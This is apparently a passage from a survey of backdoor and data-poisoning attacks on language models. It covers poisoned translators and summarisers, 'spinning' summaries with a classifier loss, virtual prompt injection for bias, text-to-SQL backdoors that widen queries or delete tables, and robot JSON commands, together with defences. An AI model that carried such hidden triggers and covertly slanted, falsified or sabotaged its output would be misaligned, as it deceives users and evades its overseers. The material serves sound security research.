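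The output format could explain some of the damage from ONION. A review with a few words missing usually still sounds positive or negative, but a short factual answer may depend on the words that ONION deletes.

It could also help to explain the results of clean fine-tuning. "Positive" is the correct label for many clean reviews, so further training keeps rewarding the model for producing it, while the same training pushes the model away from "42" because that is almost never a correct answer. The success rule also widens the gap. After clean fine-tuning, the sentiment models, including Qwen, still mislabelled 6% to 9% of ordinary reviews, so some triggered reviews would be labelled "positive" even without a backdoor. A model would hardly ever answer "42" by mistake. But ordinary errors are too rare to account for an ASR of 33% or more.

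But the two tasks differ in more than their outputs. The question-answering backdoor was harder to implant. At a poison rate of 1%, its ASR was below 6% on all three models, compared with 24% to 46% for sentiment. The models also had more left to learn about answering questions. Clean fine-tuning raised their F1 by almost 0.2 but barely changed Gemma's sentiment accuracy, so it may have altered the question-answering models more and overwritten more of the backdoor. Input length and the mix of languages differed too. And because these models write "42" as a fixed string, the comparison doesn't show how well a backdoor that moves a span would survive the same defences.

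## Changing translations and summaries

Translators and summarisers are sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one text and write another. Most sentences have several good translations and most articles have many good summaries, so an attacker can change the output without making it wrong. This is impossible when a model must return one correct label.

### One token at a time

These models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the input and on everything written so far. The probability of an output y with n tokens, given the input x, is therefore a product:

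$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model is summarising a story about a small fall in bicycle sales at Acme and has written "Sales at Acme". The table gives invented probabilities for two continuations. In each product, the first number is the probability of the verb and the second is the probability of the adverb after that verb.

| | "dipped slightly" | "slumped badly" |
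|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Trigger favours "slumped" | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |

The trigger directly affects only the choice of verb. It doesn't make "badly" any more likely once the model has written "slumped", but the model now writes "slumped" eight times as often, so "slumped badly" also becomes eight times as likely. The following sentences will probably describe a slump too.

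Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI round on large language models in which one trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a poisoned model received only "mercury", it wrote the other two words. Fine-tuning had made each word of the phrase extremely likely to follow the one before, which made the backdoor easy to detect.

If an attacker wants to change one word in the middle of a correct translation, the model has to resume the correct translation after the changed word. The input makes this easier because the probability of every output token still depends on it. Grammar can also force the change to start before the target word. To write "la voiture" (the car) instead of "le train" (the train), a model translating into French has to change the article before it reaches the noun.

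### Three payloads

A correct summary of the bicycle story might be "Acme sold 2,000 bicycles in May, slightly fewer than in April." The table shows three payloads, from most obvious to subtlest.

| Payload | Possible summary under the trigger |
|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Bananas are yellow. |
| Changed word | Acme sold 2,000 pianos in May, slightly fewer than in April. |
| Changed tone | Acme managed to sell only 2,000 bicycles in May, down from April. |

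The fixed sentence is the same for every input, like the target label of a sentiment classifier. The changed word makes a statement false, but only someone who knows the story would notice. The changed tone leaves every fact correct, so even a reader who checks the summary against the story will find a slant but no error.

How obvious a payload is also depends on the reader. People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they may accept any fluent sentence that fits the context.

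### Changed words and fixed sentences

In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) tested both of the cruder payloads on translating English into German and Czech and on summarising news articles. They assumed an attacker who can alter a few training examples but not the model or the training process.

The attack used the surname Brunson as its trigger. To poison a translation pair, it replaced "him" or "her" in the English sentence with the name, which left the sentence fluent, and put an offensive word in the corresponding place in the translation. For summarization, the poisoned examples were articles whose summaries mentioned the same person. An attempt counted as successful if the offensive word appeared anywhere in the output.

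The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at two poison rates, given as percentages of the whole training set. The last two columns are for the higher rate. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, and ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between a summary and a human one. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model and task | ASR, 0.02% poison | ASR, 0.2% poison | ASR on tweets | Change in clean score |
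|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, German | 90.3% | 96.7% | 93.8% | −0.02 BLEU |
| Transformer, Czech | 81.4% | 93.6% | 90.6% | −0.03 BLEU |
| Convolutional network, German | 82.6% | 89.4% | 75.6% | −0.15 BLEU |
| Transformer already trained on clean data, German | 31.3% | 76.5% | 84.7% | −0.07 BLEU |
| BART-large, summaries | 61.2% | 90.3% | 83.1% | −0.13 ROUGE-1 |

A rate of 0.02% is about 900 sentence pairs for German, 200 for Czech and fewer than 60 articles for the summaries. The tweets are a more realistic test because they are 1,000 real messages that already contained the name, in any position. The standard translation test set had only 91 sentences with a suitable pronoun.

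The success rule does not, however, check whether the rest of a triggered translation is correct, and the tweets have no reference translations to compare with. The attack is also an easy case of changing a word, because the offensive word replaces the translation of the name. In effect, the model learns a wrong translation for one name. Changing a sum of money whenever a certain name appears elsewhere in a contract would be harder, because the model would have to connect two separate parts of the text.

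A failed experiment supports this reading. Chen and colleagues tried to plant the backdoor without showing the name "Brunson" and the offensive word in the same pair. In some pairs they replaced "him" with the name and left the German unchanged. In an equal number they kept "him" and put the offensive word in the German. The model learned both mappings literally, translating "Brunson" as the German for "him" and "him" as the offensive word.

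Another variant of the attack tried to make the model output its end marker at the name, so that the translation would stop there. When the name was the second word of the input, the median translation was one word long. When the name came first, the translations averaged 15 words and never stopped at the intended point. The poisoned examples used the name in place of "him" or "her", so the model had probably seen few sentences that began with the name.

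It was harder to make the model output a fixed sentence, in this case a political slogan. Poisoned examples with the name in ordinary sentences rarely produced the whole slogan, so the researchers used two-word inputs such as "Go Brunson" instead. With these examples at a poison rate of 0.2%, the ASR was 99.5% with the name at the start of the input, 46.0% with the name in a random position and 53.3% on the tweets.

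A successful attack sometimes replaced only part of the output. In the published examples, the model produced only the slogan for short inputs. For some longer inputs, it replaced the name with the slogan and then translated the rest of the sentence.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a trained English–French translation model for one pass over a dataset of 40.8 million sentence pairs. The payload was a fixed French sentence directing readers to "our website" for more information about "the election", followed by the correct translation. An attacker could use such a sentence to send people to a fraudulent site.

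The trigger was the same look-alike letters as in the question-answering attack, placed in the first three characters of the sentence. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, the ASR on 1,000 test sentences was close to 100%. BLEU on clean text was on average 0.32 points higher than the 44.03 from fine-tuning on clean data alone. The 0.05% rate, about 20,000 pairs, was the lowest tested, so the result does not show how few poisoned pairs would be enough.

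The backdoor also depended on the position of the look-alikes. The model was trained on examples with the trigger at the start, and the ASR was 99.8% with the trigger there. It fell to 35.6% with the trigger in a random position and to 5.7% with it at the end. The payload always opened the translation, so the model had to start generating it at the first token, which may be why the backdoor worked best with the trigger at the start of the input.

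In a second version, the trigger was a machine-written sentence at the end of the input. Poisoning 0.2% of the data gave an attack success rate above 92%. In the published example, the payload appears at the end of the output, where the translation of the trigger sentence should be.

### Spinning a summary

An attacker can copy the same word or sentence into every poisoned example, but changing the tone of summaries requires a different slanted summary for each article. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) point out in *Spinning Language Models* that the attacker would have to write thousands of these summaries by hand or already have the model that the attack is meant to produce.

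Their solution, which they call spinning, uses a second model during training. This model is an ordinary classifier that scores text for the property the attacker wants, such as positive sentiment. The attacker freezes the classifier and trains only the summariser, so this attack requires control of the training process.

The summariser outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each position, but the scoring model takes words as input. Choosing the most likely word would block the gradient, which training uses to update the summariser's weights. The attack therefore gives the scoring model a pseudo-word, which is an average of word vectors weighted by their probabilities. If the summariser gives "fell" a probability of 0.7 and "rose" 0.3, the pseudo-word is 0.7 times the vector for "fell" plus 0.3 times the vector for "rose". A small change in these probabilities then produces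 a small change in the score, so training can use the score to adjust the summariser.

Let x be an ordinary article with the reference summary y, and let x* and ỹ be the same article and summary with the trigger in them. The wanted property is z and its opposite is z̄. Training minimises

$$\ell = \alpha L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{prop}}(x^*, z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x^*, \tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{prop}}(x, \bar{z})\Big].$$

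L_task measures how far the summary is from the reference, and L_prop measures how far the scoring model's output is from the stated property. The number α balances summary quality against spin, and c reduces the weight of the terms in brackets.

| Term | What it trains the model to do |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{task}}(x, y)$ | Summarise ordinary articles well |
| $L_{\text{prop}}(x^*, z)$ | Give the summary the wanted property when the trigger is present |
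| $L_{\text{task}}(x^*, \tilde{y})$ | Keep the summary accurate when the trigger is present |
| $L_{\text{prop}}(x, \bar{z})$ | Avoid the wanted property when the trigger is absent |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov varied c to show why the bracketed terms matter. Without those terms, 99.5% of triggered summaries counted as positive, but ROUGE-1 fell to 1.8, so the summaries had almost nothing to do with the articles. At full weight (c = 1), only 43.1% of triggered summaries counted as positive, and the share of ordinary summaries that did so fell from about 41% to 21.7%. They used c = 4 for the main summarising experiments.

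The trigger can be any name that appears in the news, so the attacker does not need to edit the articles that people later summarise. To create training examples, the attacker finds a name that appears in both an article and its summary and replaces it with the trigger in both. If only the article contained the trigger, the model would learn never to mention that name in a summary.

The table gives the main results. The summariser was BART with 140 million parameters, trained on BBC news. The property columns show the share of outputs that the scoring model assigned to the wanted label. Lower perplexity is better.

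| Task and wanted property | Quality, original → spun with trigger | Property, original | Property, spun without trigger | Property, spun with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, positive | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.2 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| Summary, toxic | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.3 | 31.3% | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| Summary, supports the idea of "success" | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 38.8 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 43.4% |
| German–English translation, sentiment | BLEU 39.4 → 32.1 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% |
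| Text generation with GPT-2, positive | Perplexity 26.3 → 29.4 | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% |

Spinning reduced the quality of the summaries only slightly, but it clearly damaged the translations. Translation allows less freedom than summarisation, and in a short sentence one different word can change the meaning.

The attack makes summaries more positive on average, but about a third of the triggered summaries still did not count as positive. Some stories, such as reports of deaths, cannot be summarized both accurately and positively, and the trigger's position also affects the result. In tests with 15 other triggers, including invented names, the share of positive summaries ranged from 50% to 71%. ROUGE-1 fell by at most 2.4 points.

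A successful spin can be subtle. In one example, the source article reports that a lion has escaped from a South African park and mentions that another lion had mauled a woman a week earlier. The original model's summary covers only the escape, while the summary with negative spin also accurately reports the mauling.

Other outputs were less faithful. In the first version of the work, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), an ordinary summary states that Michelin agreed to buy a tyre business for an undisclosed sum. The summary with positive spin contradicts this by giving a price of £1.5 billion, and it also adds a sales target. ROUGE counts shared words and does not test whether a statement is true, so a good score does not prove that a summary kept its content.

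The property scores have a similar weakness, because the same classifier guided the training and scored the results. A model can learn which words that classifier rewards. One sample from the spun GPT-2 uses "fantastic" four times, which few human readers would find persuasive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test the outputs on people, but suggest doing so in future work.

Spinning also changed some outputs when the input had no trigger. The share of GPT-2's ordinary text that was positive fell by 13.5 points. For a summariser trained on patents, the positive share fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, while ROUGE-1 hardly changed, so a check of clean performance that used only ROUGE would have missed this drop. The term that pushes ordinary outputs away from the wanted property probably caused both drops.

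A spun model can also generate the poisoned data needed to spin another model. The researchers had one summarize articles containing the trigger, kept the 79,960 summaries that were both positive and reasonably accurate, and added them to the 204,045 clean examples. A new model trained on the mixture wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles containing the trigger. The effect was about half that of the direct attack, with poisoned examples equal to 39% of the clean data.

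### A correct answer followed by an advertisement

The TrojAI team later planted a comparable backdoor in large language models. According to Reese and colleagues, the team's earlier payloads were fixed phrases that proved too easy to find, so it switched to payloads that change the meaning of an answer. The trigger was still an exact word or phrase.

The team used an open Llama model to create poisoned responses for a dataset of instructions and responses. In one version, the poisoned response answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a related fictional product. For example, someone who asked how to store bread might get sound advice followed by an advertisement for a fictional bread box.

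The trained models wrote new advertisements, often for products that suited the new question, instead of just repeating the ones in their training data. They had therefore learned a general rule, to answer and then advertise. A defender who searches the outputs for one suspicious string will not find such a backdoor, because the string differs each time.

The payload leaves the answer unchanged and adds an advertisement that depends on the question. This is easier to notice than a change of tone, since the reader can see where the advertisement begins. The attack also needed no scoring model in the training loss, because by then an existing language model could write the poisoned examples.

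### Results on newer models

Fixed text has worked well as a payload. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), the trigger makes a fine-tuned model output a cryptographic key chosen by the attacker. This is a stricter test than outputting a slogan, because one wrong character makes a key useless. The best model reliably reproduced keys of up to 100 characters when it always chose the most likely next token, and it revealed no part of the key on other prompts.

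Recent work on slanted text mostly trains on examples written by another language model, as TrojAI did. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading method, virtual prompt injection. The attacker collects questions about a topic, adds a hidden instruction such as "describe this politician negatively", and has a capable model answer them. The attacker then deletes the instruction and trains the victim model on the questions and slanted answers.

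Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors triggered by a topic or by particular tokens. They assume the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison far more data than the 5% or less common in earlier studies. Both types could produce the target behaviour while largely preserving scores on a general knowledge test. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, but neither type was good at producing positive bias.

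This qualifies the results from 2021, when spinning raised the positive share of summaries by 24 points and the negative share by only 15. Some of that difference arose because 59% of the original summariser's output was already negative. Chat models may instead describe most subjects favourably to begin with, which would leave little room for a positive shift.

*ToxScreen* (2026) includes a backdoor that makes a model negative about one public figure whenever a conversation turns to that person. The training set combines 592 poisoned examples with 500 neutral answers about other subjects, which serve the same purpose as the last term in the spinning loss. A separate language model rates the sentiment towards the person, and an answer counts as a success only if it discusses them. This is a better measure than the 2021 classifier, which scored the tone of the whole text, so a positive remark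 about anything in the article could count.

The poisoned text does not have to mention its target. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary instructions briefly. They then removed every answer that referred to the subject or showed detectable favour towards it. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject, even when Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on them.

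After training on data favouring Ronald Reagan, Qwen3 named him as its favourite in 96% of tests, Llama 3.1 in 74% and Gemma 4 in 6%, compared with 0% for models trained on clean data. The main version of the attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense, but the researchers also built versions that respond only to a password. They measured the effect mainly by asking models for their favourites, which does not show how much a summary or translation would change.

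This attack also needs much more poison than a fixed phrase does. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the data, success depended on the poisoned share. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, for simpler payloads such as gibberish. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this attack more than it weakened theirs.

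## Changing database queries

A text-to-SQL model also translates, but into SQL, the language that most programs use to get data from a database. Its input is a question in ordinary language and a list of the database's tables and their columns. Its output is a query, which the application usually sends to the database without anyone reading it.

### One condition decides which rows come back

Suppose a library keeps this table, named "books".

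| title | branch | copies |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | North | 2 |
| Birds | North | 5 |
| Cookery | South | 1 |
| Drawing | East | 3 |

For the question "Which titles does the North branch have?", a correct query is `SELECT title FROM books WHERE branch = 'North'`. SELECT names the column to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE gives the condition each row must meet. Small changes to the condition have very different effects.

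| Condition in the query | Result |
|---|---|
| Branch is North | Atlas, Birds |
| Branch is South | Cookery |
| No condition | Atlas, Birds, Cookery, Drawing |
| Branch is North, with the column name misspelt | Error message, no data |

The first three queries are valid, so the database runs them without an error. If the user asked how many copies the North branch has, dropping the condition would change the answer from 7 to 11. The user would see one plausible number and have no reason to doubt it.

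Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Security of Language Models for Code* that even a small error can make a program fail, whereas a reader can often guess what a clumsy translation means. A malformed payload is therefore harmless, but a small, well-formed one can expose data, or alter the data if it contains a write command.

### From fixed commands to edited queries

In 2022, Xutan Peng and colleagues backdoored four open-source language models to produce complete malicious commands in response to fixed trigger sentences. The attack succeeded every time without affecting normal performance. As in translation attacks that produce a fixed sentence, the model can output a memorised payload without using the rest of its input. But a memorised command that names a table works only on a database that has that table.

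Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanSQL*, instead built each payload from the correct query. Their first payload widens the condition. It takes a column that the query already tests and adds an alternative that almost every row meets. The library query would still mention the North branch but would return all four titles. If R(q) is the set of rows that the correct query q returns, and q₀ is the same query without its condition, then

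$$R(q) \subseteq R(\pi(q)) \subseteq R(q_0),$$

where π is the payload map.

The second payload keeps the correct query and attaches another one, b, whose rows appear in the same result:

$$R(\pi(q)) = R(q) \cup R(b).$$

The attached query reads either the list of tables in the database or personal data such as names and passwords. SQL combines two queries only if they return the same number of columns, so this payload must return as many columns as the correct query. To produce valid training examples, the researchers' program converted each query into a tree of its parts, inserted the payload in the right place and checked that the result ran.

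Researchers poisoned Spider, a standard set of questions about databases on many subjects, and fine-tuned six text-to-SQL models on 8,577 clean and 9,420 poisoned examples. Every model produced the intended type of payload for more than 99% of questions containing a trigger. On clean questions, 67% to 76% of the models' queries exactly matched the reference before poisoning, and poisoning changed that share by between −1.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

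The attack also worked with much less poisoned data. With one poisoned example for every 50 clean ones, its success rate against the LGESQL model was still above 97.5%. With one for every 100, or about 86 poisoned examples, the rate was 86.3%.

The overall clean score did not reflect a drop on the parts of SQL that combine two queries, where LGESQL's F1 on clean questions fell from 61.6% to 55.2% with the full amount of poison. These parts are rare in the clean data, and the second payload uses one of them.

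Only 69% to 78% of triggered questions produced a query that fully matched the poisoned reference, so the models often attached the right payload to an otherwise wrong query. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn to link a trigger to a payload far more easily than they learn to translate a question into a query. They argue that mistakes elsewhere in the query do not matter if it runs, but their ASR counts queries that contain the payload whether or not they run.

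The trigger for the second payload is also a problem because it is a fluent request at the end of the question, such as one to show the tables of the database, whereas the first payload uses rare letter groups scattered through the question. A model that lists the tables is arguably doing what the user asked. Running unpoisoned models on the same questions would show how much of the success is due to the backdoor, but the paper gives no such result for the six fine-tuned models.

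The paper gives a partial answer for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The researchers put poisoned examples in the prompt instead of training the model, so this is not strictly a backdoor. Codex never produced the payloads without examples, but with the poisoned examples the attack success rate (ASR) reached 89%.

### Less visible triggers

*Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToxicSQL, an attack with less conspicuous triggers and much less poison. One trigger is the word "sudo", which Unix users type to run a command as administrator. Two others are a double question mark and a colon at the end of the question. An attempt counted as successful only if the query contained the payload and ran.

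The table gives the ASR for T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, on Spider's development set.

| Effect of the payload | "sudo" | Double question mark | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database ignores the condition | 85.8% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Condition is always true | 70.9% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Database waits before answering | 83.1% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Second command deletes a table | 73.4% | 73.2% | 72.3% |

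The poison rate was 10% of the clean data for the deletion payload and 4.47% for the others. The unpoisoned model's queries returned the correct result for 61.5% of clean questions, and the twelve poisoned models scored between 60.0% and 61.7%.

The first two payloads both make the condition irrelevant, but the first succeeded more often. This may be because the database never reads the condition under the first payload, so a mistake in it cannot stop the query from running. ToxicSQL's figures are lower than TrojanSQL's 99%, but ToxicSQL used far less poison and a stricter success rule, so its backdoors are not necessarily weaker.

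Larger models were also vulnerable. The ASR was between 69% and 86% for a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 80.5% for the deletion payload on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to recognise unsafe content. A single T5-Base model learned three triggers, each with its own payload, from about 100 poisoned examples per trigger, with ASRs of 59%, 81% and 82%.

ToxicSQL's attack to make queries ignore the condition succeeded in 79.4% of cases at a poison rate of 0.44% (about 31 examples), in 61.3% at 0.24% (about 17 examples), and in none at 0.11% (about eight examples). The number of examples needed is about as low as Lelle's for a single label, so training a model to edit a correct query does not seem to take more poison than training it to give a fixed output, at least when the edit follows a simple rule.

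With 31 poisoned examples, however, T5-Base answered only 56% to 57% of clean questions correctly, about five points below the unpoisoned model. Less poison is unlikely to lower accuracy more, so the drop may be due to chance differences between training runs. Either way, these runs do not show that 31 examples can plant the backdoor without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

It is also unclear how some payloads met the success rule. The delay payload uses a MySQL function, but Spider's databases run on SQLite, which doesn't have that function built in. Another payload is designed to cause an error message, yet it had an ASR of 68% even though the rule requires valid results. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they ran these queries.

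The punctuation triggers were hard to spot. The ONION defence, which looks for unpredictable words, flagged 78% of questions with a traditional rare-letter trigger and 46% of those with "sudo". It flagged 26% of questions with a double question mark and none with a colon, compared with 8% of clean questions. No question in the researchers' datasets contained these punctuation marks, but people often type two question marks in a chat box, so they could activate the backdoor by accident.

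Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, even though its payloads are never correct outputs. The researchers poisoned a model using 80% of the training set, then fine-tuned it on the remaining 20%, about 1,400 clean questions. The attack success rate rose from 75.1% to 77.1% for the delay payload and fell from 80.3% to 77.6% for the payload that makes the database ignore the condition. Clean fine-tuning worked much better in Lackner's question-answering tests, but those tests used more examples and different models.

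### From queries to charts

In *VisPoison*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked models that turn a request into a chart specification, which combines a chart type with a database query. They used three payloads. The first widens the query's condition, as in TrojanSQL, so that the chart shows data the user did not ask for. The second replaces the correct chart type with a bar chart. The third adds a condition that practically no row can meet, which leaves the chart empty. They call this denial of service, although the database keeps working.

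The models were trained on 5,084 clean and 5,084 poisoned examples from nvBench, a standard dataset for this task. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for five of the models.

| Model | Extra data | Wrong chart type | Empty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Vis | 75.3% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| Transformer | 80.4% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| ncNet | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| RGVisNet | 99.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
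| CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On clean requests, the share of specifications that exactly matched the reference fell by at most 0.7 points, and for some models it rose by up to 2.4.

Seq2Vis and the Transformer were worse at exposing extra data, and the trigger is a better explanation for this than the complexity of the payload. The extra-data payload is triggered by rare letter groups in varying positions, while the other two depend on the first word of the request. Changing the chart type only requires changing one word to a fixed value, whereas exposing extra data requires the model to reuse a column from its own condition and add a test that suits the column's data type. But the empty-chart payload has the same requirement, and both models produced it over 93% of the time.

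Li and colleagues intended ordinary users to activate the first-word triggers by accident. A request that begins with "A" produces the wrong chart type, and one that begins with "Using" produces an empty chart. In the dataset, 5.9% of requests begin with "A" but only 0.009% begin with "Using". Unless real users phrase their requests differently from those in the dataset, they would almost never activate the second trigger.

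A later version of the paper compares VisPoison with ToxicSQL. Both had an ASR of at least 98% on two models. The researchers then showed a language model each request and the resulting specification, and asked whether the specification looked suspicious. This check caught 77% of the ToxicSQL attacks and 65% of the VisPoison attacks. The difference may be because payloads built from the query's own columns are harder to recognise, but the two attacks also used different triggers, which the language model could see.

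### What the database would have blocked

A query can do only what the database allows the application's account to do. The table shows which effects a read-only account would stop and which other limits would help.

| Effect of the payload | Read-only account | Other limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or changes data | Blocks it | Accepting only one command per request |
| Returns rows that the question excluded | No effect | Permissions for individual rows, if the user may not see them |
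| Returns personal data from another table | No effect | No access to that table or column |
| Makes the database wait | No effect | A time limit on queries |
| Produces a wrong or empty chart | No effect | None, because the query reads only permitted data |

The most destructive payload, deleting tables, is the easiest to stop, because an application that only answers questions does not need permission to delete them. ToxicSQL's success rate of about 73% for deletion measures how often the model produces the command, but the command would fail if the application's database account lacked that permission. The TrojanSQL, ToxicSQL and VisPoison papers do not report any tests with a restricted account.

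The harm from a payload that widens a query's condition depends on where the application enforces its access rules. Suppose each librarian may see only the books at their own branch. If the application relies on the model to add the branch condition to every query, the payload removes the only restriction. If the database applies the rule itself, the widened query still returns only that branch's books. If every librarian may read the whole table, an attacker gains nothing from the backdoor, because any librarian can already ask for all the titles, but a user who unknowingly activates it gets a wrong answer.

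Database permissions can also limit the payload that attaches a second query, since the account may not need access to passwords. Hiding the list of tables is harder because the application already gives the model a description of the database, and the account may need to read that list to produce the description.

In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a website's form. Websites usually prevent this with parameterised queries. The developer writes the query in advance and leaves gaps for values, and the database never treats what a visitor types as a command. Parameterised queries do not stop a backdoored text-to-SQL model, because the model writes the command itself and the payload is part of it. A stricter design would let the model only choose from a list of prepared queries and fill in the values. This would block added conditions and second commands, but the system could answer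 fewer questions, and a backdoored model could still fill in a wrong value, such as "South" instead of "North".

A backdoor can also remove this protection from software that a model writes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a coding model that writes parameterised queries when its prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes database code that is open to injection when the year is 2024. The payload does no damage until someone exploits this weakness in the finished program. A restricted account would limit the damage here too.

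Lin and colleagues also tried two tools that check SQL code and reviewed 189 rules from a third. None of them flagged the ToxicSQL queries. A query that returns too many rows can still be well written. To identify it as harmful, a checker would need information about what the user asked for or which rows that user may see.

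## Changing the JSON commands sent to a robot

The kind of backdoor attack that makes a text-to-SQL model return the wrong data can also change how a robot moves. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested this on language models that turn a request such as "go forward" into a command in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. They found that poisoning the JSON reliably changed what the robot did, but poisoning the models' plain-language output did not.

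### From a request to a movement

The robot runs on ROS 2, a common set of software for connecting a robot's parts. A program called a node passes the user's request to the language model, which restates it as a plain-language instruction. The node then prompts the model for a JSON command that sets the robot's velocity. Finally, the node reads the JSON and publishes the velocity to the software that moves the robot.

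*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conversion step as a core component of robots controlled by language models. As with a database query, a harmful output has no effect unless it is a valid command.

The attacker fine-tunes a model with low-rank adaptation and supplies it to the robot's builder. Xie and Wei-Kocsis fine-tuned four models this way, including one from DeepSeek, using about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples. The poisoned examples made up 37.5% of the mixture. The trigger was the phrase "robot car", and the payload was a left turn.

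They tested the models in the Turtlesim simulator and on a small robot car. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Using turtlesim, ros2, and rqt*, Turtlesim is a lightweight program for beginners that moves a turtle around a screen. The simulator can show whether the malicious command arrives, but not how a vehicle behaves among obstacles, so the tests on the car matter more.

### Poisoning the instruction or the command

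The researchers built two poisoned datasets. One pairs triggered requests with a wrong plain-language instruction, and the other pairs them with a wrong JSON command. The table shows the effect on a triggered request to go forward.

| | Poisoned instruction | Poisoned JSON |
|---|---|---|
| What the training data changes | The plain-language instruction | The JSON command |
| Typical JSON command after the trigger | Go forward | Turn left |
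| Attack success rate (ASR) | No figure given | About 83% on average |

An attempt counted as successful only if the user had asked for a different motion and the robot then turned left. On clean requests, the models with poisoned JSON produced the correct motion more than 93% of the time, and the robot still responded in under a second.

### Why the second step undid the attack

Let x be the user's request, z the plain-language instruction and c the JSON command. The second prompt contains the request as well as the instruction, so the probability of a command is

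$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, z).$$

Poisoning the instruction mainly changes the first factor, P(z | x). But if z is "turn left" and x is "go forward", the model can still follow x when it writes the command. If the trigger corrupts the instruction 90% of the time, and the second step follows a corrupted instruction 10% of the time, the robot makes the wrong turn in only 9% of cases. It would do so in 90% of cases if the second step saw only the instruction and always followed it.

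Poisoning the JSON changes the second factor directly. The trigger is part of the request, so it is still present when the model writes the command, and no later step uses the request again. Xie and Wei-Kocsis conclude that a backdoor has to match the format that the robot's software executes. A simpler explanation is that it has to be in the last step that can override the others. Removing the request from the second prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

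A similar split can appear between a model's reasoning and its final answer. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, fine-tuned a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In their poisoned examples, the question and final answer are correct, but the reasoning drifts to a different mathematical problem. At the highest poison rate, when 17.4% of the mixture was poisoned, 63.75% of the test reasoning ended on a wrong problem, but only 14% of the final answers did. The model often returned to the original question at the marker that opens the answer.

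These examples all paired bad reasoning with a good answer, which may have taught the model to ignore its own reasoning. In a further test, Foerster and colleagues also poisoned the final answers in the training data for one of the three links between problems. The model's share of poisoned answers rose to 84% for that link but stayed at about 14% for the other two, where the training answers were still good.

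Poisoning the reasoning as well as the final decision does not weaken an attack. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) poisoned both in models that plan for cars and household robots, and reached an ASR of nearly 100% with trigger words.

A corrupted plan doesn't always fade, either. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked attacks through agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and feed the results into their next step. With a GPT model, triggers planted at the planning stage persisted in 43.58% of cases. At least one of these planning attacks puts poisoned examples in the prompt instead of training the model, so the figure is not for backdoors alone. It still gives reason to doubt that poison in plain language is harmless in general.

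This makes it more important to know how often the attack in the robot study worked. Xie and Wei-Kocsis give no rate and say only that the poisoned instruction did not reliably change the command. That could mean never or a third of the time, and a robot that turns the wrong way a third of the time is dangerous.

### One command out of four

The robot had only four motions, and the payload was always the same motion. The model therefore had to pick one of four outputs, which is close to classification with the label written in JSON. Unlike the SQL models, which widened a query's condition, it never had to change part of a correct command.

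An 83% success rate is not especially high for such a simple payload. Lelle's backdoor in a prompt filter worked on every triggered prompt in its first run, with a similar amount of clean data and a twelfth as much poisoned data. Given this gap, we can learn little from the study about how few poisoned examples an attacker would need. The gap doesn't show that JSON is harder to poison, because the models and the criteria for success differ.

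The backdoor may also be easier to notice than the clean score suggests. The system was right almost every time before poisoning, so a score just above 93% could mean about one wrong movement in every 15 requests. The owner of a robot car might well use the phrase "robot car", which the clean test requests didn't include, so ordinary users could set off the backdoor more often than those tests imply.

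In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) had nearly perfect results with a JSON controller that allows six actions. Their payload was again one fixed command, an emergency stop. This is not a trained backdoor, because they wrote the malicious rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives the model. The trigger was a sequence of three past moves by the robot, which they inserted into its history by hand.

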